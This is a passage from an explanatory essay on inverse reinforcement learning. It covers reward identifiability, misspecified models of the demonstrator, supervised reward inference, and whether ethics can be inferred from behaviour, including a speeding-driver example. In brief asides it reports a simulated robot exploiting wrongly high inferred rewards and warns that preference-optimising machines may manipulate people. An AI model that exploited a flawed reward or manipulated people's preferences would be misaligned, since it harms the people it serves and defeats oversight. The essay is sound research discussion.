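
= Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the guess satisfies the equation. The equation has only one solution, so every Q-value in a state falls by the same amount, h(s). This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula by exp(−β · h(s)), which cancels. The proof also works for the soft Bellman equation of maximum causal entropy, because lowering every Q-value in a state by h(s) also lowers the soft value by h(s).

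As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal only the differences between Q-values within a state. With two states and two actions, the observer has to infer four rewards from two differences. In general, demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, even if the observer knows β, the discount factor and all the transition probabilities.

### When the wrong reward does harm

As long as the road to the beach stays open, a learner does no worse by using the alternative rewards. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state s by the same amount, h(s), so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

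Now suppose a flood closes the road, and anyone who sets off has to turn back. Under the true rewards, each attempt gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is to stay at home. Under the alternative rewards, each attempt gives a reward of 1. A learner with the alternative rewards predicted the person's behaviour perfectly before the flood, but now it sets off every hour and gets a total true reward of −2 instead of 0.

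Watching the person after the flood would have shown which rewards they had. At β = 1, someone with the true rewards would still set off 27% of the time, and someone with the alternative rewards 73% of the time. The observer would then know the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which affects no choice here. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to determine rewards up to a constant.

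A second demonstrator with a different discount factor can help in the same way, but only if both people have the same rewards. Someone who ignored the future would choose by immediate reward alone, and so would set off 27% or 73% of the time even with the road open.

Another remedy is to fix the reward of one action or of a reference policy in each state, as the 2025 regression method did. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero, which determined the rewards for reading on.

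Such an assumption is risky, however, because the observer cannot detect a mistake in it from the demonstrations. In the beach example, the observer might naturally assume that staying put is always worth zero. Only the alternative reward function in the table would then fit the person's choices. The observer would predict those choices perfectly but would still send a car down a flooded road.

A learner that cannot get more evidence can still limit how much it loses by being wrong about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss instead. Suppose the road is closed and the two reward functions in the table are the only candidates. Staying at home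 loses nothing if the first is true and 2 if the second is. Setting off every hour loses 2 if the first is true and nothing if the second is. Setting off at random half the time loses 1 in either case, so it has the smallest worst-case loss.

This worst-case loss also indicates whether the missing information matters. The loss is zero with the road open, because one policy is best under both reward functions, so further demonstrations would be unnecessary. It is 1 if the road is closed. It therefore seems right to treat the ambiguity as a property of the task as well as the data.

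### A reward and a planner that both have to be inferred

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the observer doesn't know this. They described a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) equals the person's actual policy π.

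Suppose the person at the beach is now perfectly regular, and always goes there and stays. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and picks the best action | Each hour at the beach is worth 2 and the trip costs 1 |
| Plans ahead and picks the worst action | Each hour at the beach is worth −2 and the trip earns 1 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
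| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Goes to the beach and stays, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

The last three pairs are degenerate. In two of them the reward function is only a copy of the behaviour, and in the third the planner is the copy. They are absurd as accounts of a person, and one might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to rule them out.

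Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it does not. They measured the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. A few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy π, and a few more can wrap π up as a degenerate pair. Therefore

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

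where c is the length of the extra lines and does not depend on the person. Reversing the sign of the rewards and of the planner, as in the second row of the table, also takes only a few lines.

Simplicity can therefore favour the true pair by at most a small fixed amount, and may well count against it. The true pair has to separate a person's aims from their mistakes, and the behaviour alone does not contain the information needed to do that. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because π can include what the person does in all of them.

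The pairs in the table predict the same behaviour but imply different ways to help. If the first pair is right, the person would be grateful for a lift to the beach, but if the second is right, a friend should keep them at home.

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing beyond simplicity, and fairly modest assumptions break the tie between the pairs. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the second pair is wrong. If they respond to incentives, the last pair is wrong too. Suppose we pay the person well to stay at home, and they stay. An observer who assumes the person wants the money can rule out both pairs. A payment that arrives only after a small loss would distinguish someone who plans ahead from someone who takes the highest immediate reward.

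Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis players, which assumed that a server wants to win the game. Because this assumption fixed the reward, the researchers could use the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

This does not strictly refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer assumes, rather than learning it from the data, that the person wants the money and plans the same way when nobody is paying. But few people would seriously dispute these assumptions, so I read the theorem as a reason to state them openly rather than to give up on IRL.

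### Which wrong assumptions matter

Most IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually the Boltzmann formula. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) studied what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that the inferred reward function is then almost always wrong too. However, some wrong reward functions are harmless.

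An error in β is the mildest case because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies the same in every environment. The error matters only when a learner uses that scale, such as when it averages the rewards of several people or weighs a reward against the penalty for asking a question.

A demonstrator's mistakes can also depart from the Boltzmann formula. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate found that assuming the formula still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. This result helps only while the best action remains available. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a person takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. At β = 1, the learner infers that both of the others are 2.9 worse than the best. If the best route closes, the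 learner will rate the remaining two equally, even though one is worth 9 and the other 0.

Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose a third set of rewards for the beach gives 2 for setting off, −1 for each hour there, −6 for going home and 0 for staying at home. This is another shaped version of the true rewards, with h equal to 6 at the beach, so it produces exactly the same choices at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.9, setting off is worth 17 under the true rewards but −3.4 under the new ones, so the best policy under the new ones is to stay at home.

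Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for a person whose discount factor is 0.5. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, so the learner draws the same conclusion from either, and its policy for 0.9 must be wrong for one of them. If rewards can be large, a much smaller error in the discount factor is enough to make the policy wrong. For example, with rewards of 29 for setting off, −28 for each hour at the beach and −60 for going home, the person's choices at 0.5 are again unchanged, but at 0.51 staying at home is already better. Limiting the size of the rewards reduces this danger.

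The same argument applies to transition probabilities, because rewards that are equivalent under the true probabilities may not be equivalent under those the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate proved such results for both the discount factor and the transition probabilities in the standard IRL models. Schwarzer and colleagues add that a 2023 study of problems with continuous actions found that arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

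Inferring values from a demonstration requires accounting for the demonstrator's beliefs as well as the learner's. A person who sets off without having heard about the flood looks just like someone who knows about it but goes because they enjoy the drive.

Even an observer who can see the rewards may not be able to work out those beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and an observer wants to predict which treatment the AI would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. The paper constructs two models of the disease that agree on everything observed so far. For the new patients, the success rates of the two treatments are 20% and 80% under one model and 80% and 40% under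 the other. The observer can't tell from the AI's past decisions which model it relies on, and so can't predict its choice.

### A test with the wrong β

The argument that an error in β is harmless assumes unlimited data. With few demonstrations, the β that the learner assumes also determines how much weight it gives each one. Suppose a person with a β of 1 prefers a₁ to a₂ by 1 unit, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to this preference and its opposite. The person will pick a₂ 27% of the time. After a single choice of a₂, a learner that assumes a β of 5 assigns 99% probability to the person preferring a₂, while one that assumes 0.5 assigns only 62%.

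Bajgar and colleagues tested this in 2026 with QVIRL, their variational method. They chose four values of β that produced distinct behaviour on small grids, from random to optimal, and tested every combination of the demonstrator's β and the learner's β. They repeated this 30 times, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly best action.

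With little data, the learner did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they really were. As the number of demonstrations grew, matching the assumed β to the true one mattered more. Overall, it was better to underestimate β slightly than to overestimate it. The test did not cover new environments, and it measured how well the action probabilities matched, not how much reward the learner earned. Still, a designer who is unsure of β should probably assume a somewhat unreliable demonstrator.

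A learner can also do without a formula for demonstrators' mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The learner rules out every reward function under which any demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit, and keeps the rest.

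Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues proved that if the demonstrators together cover enough different behaviour, the set can come close to the set of reward functions under which the best policy is optimal. This holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also constructed cases in which maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error while their method has almost none.

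The limits have to be true, however. If someone declares a poor demonstrator nearly perfect, the learner may rule out the correct reward. A reward that is equal everywhere also satisfies every limit, as it satisfied Ng and Russell's condition, so the learner still needs another rule for choosing among rewards.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often give demonstrations before they know what they like or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. The person learns how much they liked each film, but an observer sees only which films they chose.

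What the observer can learn depends on how the person learns. If the person's regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start, grows more slowly than the number of choices, the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's regret. In a problem with several states, the observer remembers the last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

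But the observer cannot learn how much the person likes the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this by considering a person who chooses the same option every time. That person has no regret whether the option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. No method can tell these cases apart, so for any method there is some person for whom its error never shrinks. Someone who always watches thrillers may find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and the difference matters when no thriller is available.

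The other possibility is that the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, using reward estimates that gradually become accurate. Such a person never stops making mistakes, and the mistakes are informative. To infer how much more one option is worth than another, the observer takes the logarithm of the ratio of how often the person chose each, and divides it by β. If someone has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 horror films and β is 1, the observer infers that thrillers are worth 1.25 more than comedies, and comedies 0.69 more than horror films.

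The early choices distort these shares, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option, and it requires the observer to know β. It is weak for options the person rarely chooses. In problems with several states, the observer recovers the Q-values this way, not the rewards behind them.

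The paper leaves open how accurately an observer can predict a learning demonstrator's eventual choice probabilities, and offers two conjectures about it. It contains proofs but no experiments. As the demonstrator gets better at choosing, the observer can learn less about the other options.

### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

Another approach is to model the causes of mistakes rather than treat them as random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that.

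Suppose a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A doughnut shop worth 10 is three steps away, and a vegetarian café worth 18 is two steps further on. At the start, the shop is worth 10/4, or 2.5, and the café 18/6, or 3, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, the shop is worth 10 and the café only 18/3, or 6, so the person goes in. Exponential discounting cannot produce this change of choice, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as the person walks.

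In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person ends up at a doughnut shop even though another branch was closer to where they started. Someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch. A learner that allows only for random noise has to treat the detour as a random error, and infers that the person likes doughnuts best. Their model applies Bayes' rule jointly to preferences, beliefs and degrees of temptation, so it can infer that the person was on the way to a café and gave in when passing the shop.

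They also ran an experiment in which participants saw the same choices as the model and judged what the person in the story preferred. Like the model, the participants attributed some of the choices to systematic departures from the best plan, and they seemed to allow for these when inferring preferences. The experiment shows how people interpret one another, but not whether their interpretations are correct, because the person in the story had no real preferences to check against.

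In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs about what their actions will do, and that those beliefs may be false. Their demonstrators were twelve people playing a lunar lander game. Because the game's goal was known, a program could attribute the players' errors to wrong ideas about how the lander would respond. It then translated their commands into ones with the effect they seemed to expect, which helped them fly.

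These methods require the researcher to specify in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. If the researcher leaves one out, the learner will still interpret that mistake as a preference. People are often tempted, misinformed and short-sighted about the same decision, but including more kinds of mistakes gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour, so it needs more data or stronger priors.

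### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues do not use a model of behaviour. Their method, supervised reward inference, learns from a collection of tasks for which somebody has recorded both the behaviour and the true reward. One neural network turns the recorded behaviour for a task into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the reward in any state from this list. The networks are trained by ordinary regression to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

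They proved that with enough training data the predicted reward approaches the posterior mean, given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that a policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value, so in the limit no method can do better on average with the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the networks are flexible enough, that training finds the best possible fit, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

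In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point, or pick up an object and place it somewhere. Schwarzer and colleagues used deliberately bad scripts as demonstrators. One script moved the arm towards the goal but acted at random much of the time. Another moved it towards a point systematically displaced from the goal, in the extreme case the goal's mirror image. The method worked well whenever each goal led to recognisably different behaviour.

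The mirror-image script resembles the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that picks the worst action. A learner could never tell from behaviour alone that the script was going the wrong way, but one that has seen the script on tasks with known rewards can reverse the direction.

In the most striking test, the scripted arm only gestured towards the place where the object should go and never picked anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. The imitation methods scored 0 or less, as one would expect, since copying the gestures would not put the object in place.

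The method needs a lot of labelled data, especially for harder tasks. The table lists scores on the same scale for a script that circled a wrong position.

| Training data | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

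When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places, and the robot exploited this. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a version of the method on grid problems that Rohin Shah and colleagues published in 2019. Shah's method uses known rewards to learn how the demonstrator plans and then searches for the reward that would produce the observed policy. With 5,000 examples, learning the rewards directly did at least as well as Shah's method for every type of biased demonstrator.

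None of this behaviour came from humans. For a robot arm in a simulator, the true reward is a line of code, and a researcher can produce thousands of examples. For people, the known rewards have to come from games, payments and set tasks. A learner trained on these would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake when they play for points as when they choose a career or care for a parent. It could not check this assumption, because it has no record of the true rewards in those cases.

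## Whether ethics can be learned from what people do

Even if a learner overcame all these obstacles and inferred exactly what people want, a machine that acted on the result could still do wrong, because people sometimes want what they themselves condemn. For example, a driver who is late may break the speed limit while believing that speeding is wrong. Speeding does save time, so the driver isn't mistaken about how to get what they want. Should a driverless car that learns from this driver speed too?

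### The case for learning from behaviour

An influential defence of learning from behaviour rests on three principles from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, states them roughly as follows:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
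3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In slides for an earlier talk, Russell (2017) wrote "values" instead of "preferences" and called behaviour the "best" source. The newer wording is easier to defend because choices are evidence of what people prefer, but it leaves open whether satisfying those preferences is ethical.

Russell's main argument is that people may not be able to put their values into words, so a machine has to respond to values nobody has written down. The driver who speeds also slows for a ball rolling into the road and gives cyclists extra room on a windy day. A traffic code covers little of this, and the driver probably couldn't list it all. Abel and colleagues raised a similar objection to Briggs and Scheutz's robot, which refuses an order if it can prove that the order breaks a rule. The robot can't take account of considerations its designers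 left out.

Uncertainty should also keep the machine open to correction. If a car is unsure how its passengers weigh time against safety, an instruction to slow down is evidence that it has the balance wrong, so it has a reason to obey. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that this need for guidance will keep AI systems safe. But the car has this reason only while it remains unsure, and only if it treats the instruction as better evidence of what the passenger wants than the passenger's own driving.

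Evidence is also plentiful. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell's observation that writing and film already show people doing things and other people reacting. The reactions are useful because they show which behaviour people disapprove of. Russell also expects companies to have a commercial reason to learn what people care about, since one household robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would ruin the industry.

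### What the driver does and what the driver endorses

Suppose the car has recorded many trips on which speeding would save no time and as many on which it would save 5 minutes. The driver later watches pairs of recordings, one at the speed limit and one above it, and says which shows better driving. The learner models the reward for speeding as an amount per minute saved, minus a fixed penalty. It applies the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, separately to the driver's actions and judgements.

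| Evidence | Favours speeding when it saves nothing | Favours speeding when it saves 5 minutes | Inferred penalty | Inferred reward per minute | Speeding is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5% | 80% | 2.94 | 0.87 | 3.4 minutes |
| Judgements | 1% | 10% | 4.60 | 0.48 | 9.6 minutes |

The driving alone shows that something holds the driver back from speeding, though this could be fear of a fine as easily as conscience. But the inferred penalty for speeding is only as large as the one the driver acts on. A car that maximised the inferred reward would speed on every trip where speeding saved 5 minutes, which is more often than the driver does. If it learned from the judgements instead, it would keep to the limit on all those trips.

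*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates the objection with a shoplifter. In one version, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and getting caught stealing it brings a penalty of 100. Buying it is worth 30, and stealing it is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. A shopper who cares about nothing else will steal whenever that chance is below about 30%, and a learner that infers these rewards perfectly will do the same.

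*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites research showing that most people cheat a little. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues more generally that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do, so observed behaviour can guide a machine only with a further premise, such as that machines ought to reflect observed human values. It uses the same research to challenge that premise, which is hard to accept if people regularly cheat. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that more data won't help, because a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or conformity, and in any case doesn't show what the person ought to have chosen.

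The logical point is sound, but it applies to every source of moral guidance. The driver's disapproval of speeding is also only a fact about the driver, and a written code is useless without the premise that machines ought to follow it. Designers have to defend some premise whichever method they use. "Do what people judge right on reflection" seems easier to defend than "do what people do", which is a reason to collect judgements as well as actions.

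### Asking people as well as watching them

Judgements can also mislead, since the driver may condemn speeding only because the question seems to call for it. Corrections have a similar problem, because a passenger who is late may give in to the same temptation as the driver and tell the car to go faster. An instruction given the evening before, or the purchase of a device that limits the car's speed, is better evidence of what the driver endorses. Buying the device is an action, so behaviour can reveal what people endorse if the learner knows which actions to interpret that way.

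A learner can model the gap by giving the driver two reward functions, one for acting and one for judging, and estimating both. Owain Evans and colleagues' model of temptation can produce such a gap, because the driver may plan to keep to the limit and then give in. But finding a gap doesn't show which reward function the car should follow. The driver may be repeating a rule learned at school while knowing from experience that the limit on this road is far too low. An explanation can help, since a driver who says "I was late" is admitting that the speeding was wrong, while one who says "the limit is out of date" is disputing it.

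The judgements in the table also oddly imply that speeding becomes acceptable once it saves more than 9.6 minutes. Nobody asked the driver about such trips. The figure comes from assuming that minutes and wrongness trade off at a fixed rate, but someone who thinks speeding is forbidden except in an emergency has no such rate.

### Norms and rewards

A large enough penalty for speeding would keep the car within the limit on any ordinary trip, so a reward function can represent a simple prohibition. Duties that depend on the past are harder to represent. If the driver has promised a nervous passenger to go slowly, the right speed depends on that promise, which can't be observed from the road and the traffic.

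Arnold and colleagues gave an example that amounts to a robot shuttling between two rooms through a hall. From the hall, it must go to the room it did not just leave. For any reward function on an MDP's states and actions, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. If the state doesn't record where the robot came from, such a policy always leaves the hall by the same door and breaks the rule almost every time. Without memory, the robot can do no better than toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

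The last room could be added to the state, but Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argued in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that designers rarely know in advance which parts of the past will matter, since knowing that is almost the same as knowing the norm. If the state held the whole history instead, the robot would never be in the same state twice, so they considered this intractable. The argument about intractability is much weaker now, because a language model's state is all the text so far, and such models cope well with texts they have never seen. Kasenberg and colleagues foresaw that a neural network might learn what to remember, but they worried that people couldn't inspect what it had learned.

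They also ran an experiment with a simulated care robot that should help a patient from when the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The signals for consent and withdrawal each had a 10% chance of occurring at each step. A standard IRL program learned from 30 correct demonstrations, but its policy gave or withheld care wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps in every one of 500 trials.

Kasenberg and colleagues attributed this to missing history, but the state did include whether the robot had given care at the previous step. A robot that obeys any new signal and otherwise repeats its last action follows the norm perfectly, and rewarding each action that fits this rule would teach the robot to follow it. But the program used one feature per state and none for actions, so it could reward only states. Because the next state depended only on the robot's action and chance, any such reward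 favours always giving care, never giving it, or neither. The experiment therefore shows the effect of poorly chosen features, and the argument about the hall still holds.

Their alternative, norm inference, looks for a rule that explains the demonstrations. It writes rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The first half of the consent norm is

G(consent given → (X care given) U consent withdrawn)

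where G means "now and always", X "at the next step" and U "until". A rule in this form tells the robot what to remember, and people can read and correct it. It also answers an objection by Abel and colleagues, who had argued that rule-based machines need all their rules in advance. But the search is slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues expected that finding the consent norm would take a long time.

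Norm inference doesn't separate what people do from what they endorse either. The method favours short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less often than a random agent would. If we count each trip as one step and ignore discounting, the driver breaks "never speed" on 42.5% of trips, and a random driver breaks it on 50%. The driver breaks "never speed when it saves no time" on 2.5% of trips, and a random driver breaks it on 25%. The second rule is longer but fits far better, so the method would probably learn the driver's habit as a norm.

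Norms can also conflict, as when the driver has promised to be on time. The algorithm in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) satisfies conflicting norms as far as possible, but the designer must set the weight of each norm. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, also by Kasenberg and Scheutz, shows how to learn these weights from demonstrations. A car that learned from this driver would give punctuality more weight than the speed limit.

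Arnold and colleagues had another reason to prefer explicit norms: people expect an agent to account for what it does. A robot in a queue might say that it has learned to stand this way, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. Only the last answer gives the norm, which a reward inferred from behaviour doesn't supply. They proposed a hybrid in which the agent maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy its norms. A car built this way could learn from drivers how to treat cyclists and take the speed limit from the law.

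### Considerations the learner cannot see

A learner also can't give weight to a consideration that its features leave out. Suppose the driver speeds on every late trip except the one in five that passes a school. A learner with no feature for schools records speeding on 80% of late trips and treats the other 20% as random lapses, so the car it controls speeds past the school.

A neural network that learns from camera images could detect the school without anyone listing it. But some considerations aren't visible in a scene. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that judging whether everyone could act in a certain way requires imagining what would happen if they did. They suggest that language models could supply approximate versions of such moral concepts, because the models have learned how people use the words for them.

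Another remedy is to identify the relevant values before estimating how much people care about them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a framework by Liscio and colleagues that makes this a separate step. Researchers have done this by talking with the people affected and analyzing texts. The learner then depends on whom the researchers talk to and what those people think to mention.

Some situations may never appear in the demonstrations. Arnold and colleagues note that a learner can't choose which behaviour it observes, and that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try everything the norms forbid. In IRL, the actions people avoid count as evidence, but only in situations the learner has seen or in new ones that share features with those.

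### Whom to watch

A designer could record only careful drivers. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that the machine's ethics would then come from the principles of whoever selected the examples. This is true, and the designer has to state and defend the standard used to select them. But the demonstrations are still useful because they supply details that the standard leaves out. A driving examiner, for example, can recognise a good driver without being able to write down everything that the driver does well.

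For most of the algorithms they reviewed, Vishwanath and colleagues found no statement of who decides what is right. They listed four papers in which designers or researchers decided, three that relied on an expert demonstrator and two that left the decision to the user. They noted that letting users decide shifts responsibility away from the developer. It would also let a driver set a car to speed, although pedestrians would bear much of the risk.

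Recording more drivers would not solve this problem, because the people who live along the road would still be missing from the demonstrations. Even if the learner knew everyone's preferences, it would still have to combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about how to do this. If every person and the machine maximise expected utility and hold the same beliefs, and the machine prefers any option that everyone prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be any of the people.

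Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that other rules may work better in practice. When people judge how harmful something is, for instance, a designer might give the most weight to the judgments of the people it would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. In the road example, this would favour the residents over the driver. Each rule has to be justified by a moral argument, which the recorded choices can inform but not replace.

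### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a machine should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of options leaves the reasons out. The driver, for example, prefers to speed because a meeting is about to start, and a learner that records only the preference can't tell whether it should also apply on a trip to the beach.

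Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a small payment for moving would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it assigns each option a single number.

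Each option could be represented by several numbers, one for each value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. They object to using one for an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life.

Preferences also change. After a year in a car that never speeds, the driver may stop minding, from reflection or from habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine that optimises for current preferences may manipulate them. One reply is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. That works for this driver, who already condemns speeding on reflection. But it doesn't settle what to do when someone's informed preferences change for other reasons, such as a deliberate decision to live differently.

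They propose that a machine should meet the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A driverless car would then follow the rules of the road whatever its passengers preferred. They argue that chatbot training already works somewhat like this. The people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

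People may fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that many systems affect outsiders so little that no common standard is necessary. Where negotiation is impractical, a machine could follow the norms that people would have agreed on. But working out those norms requires a model of what people want and value, so their values would still have to be inferred.

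Agreed standards also need interpretation. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that both logic-based and data-based machine ethics have neglected the purpose behind a norm, which a rigid reading can miss. A car that keeps to the speed limit on an empty road while its passenger bleeds to death obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. No code lists every such exception, so the car would need to know which exceptions people make and which they excuse in others.
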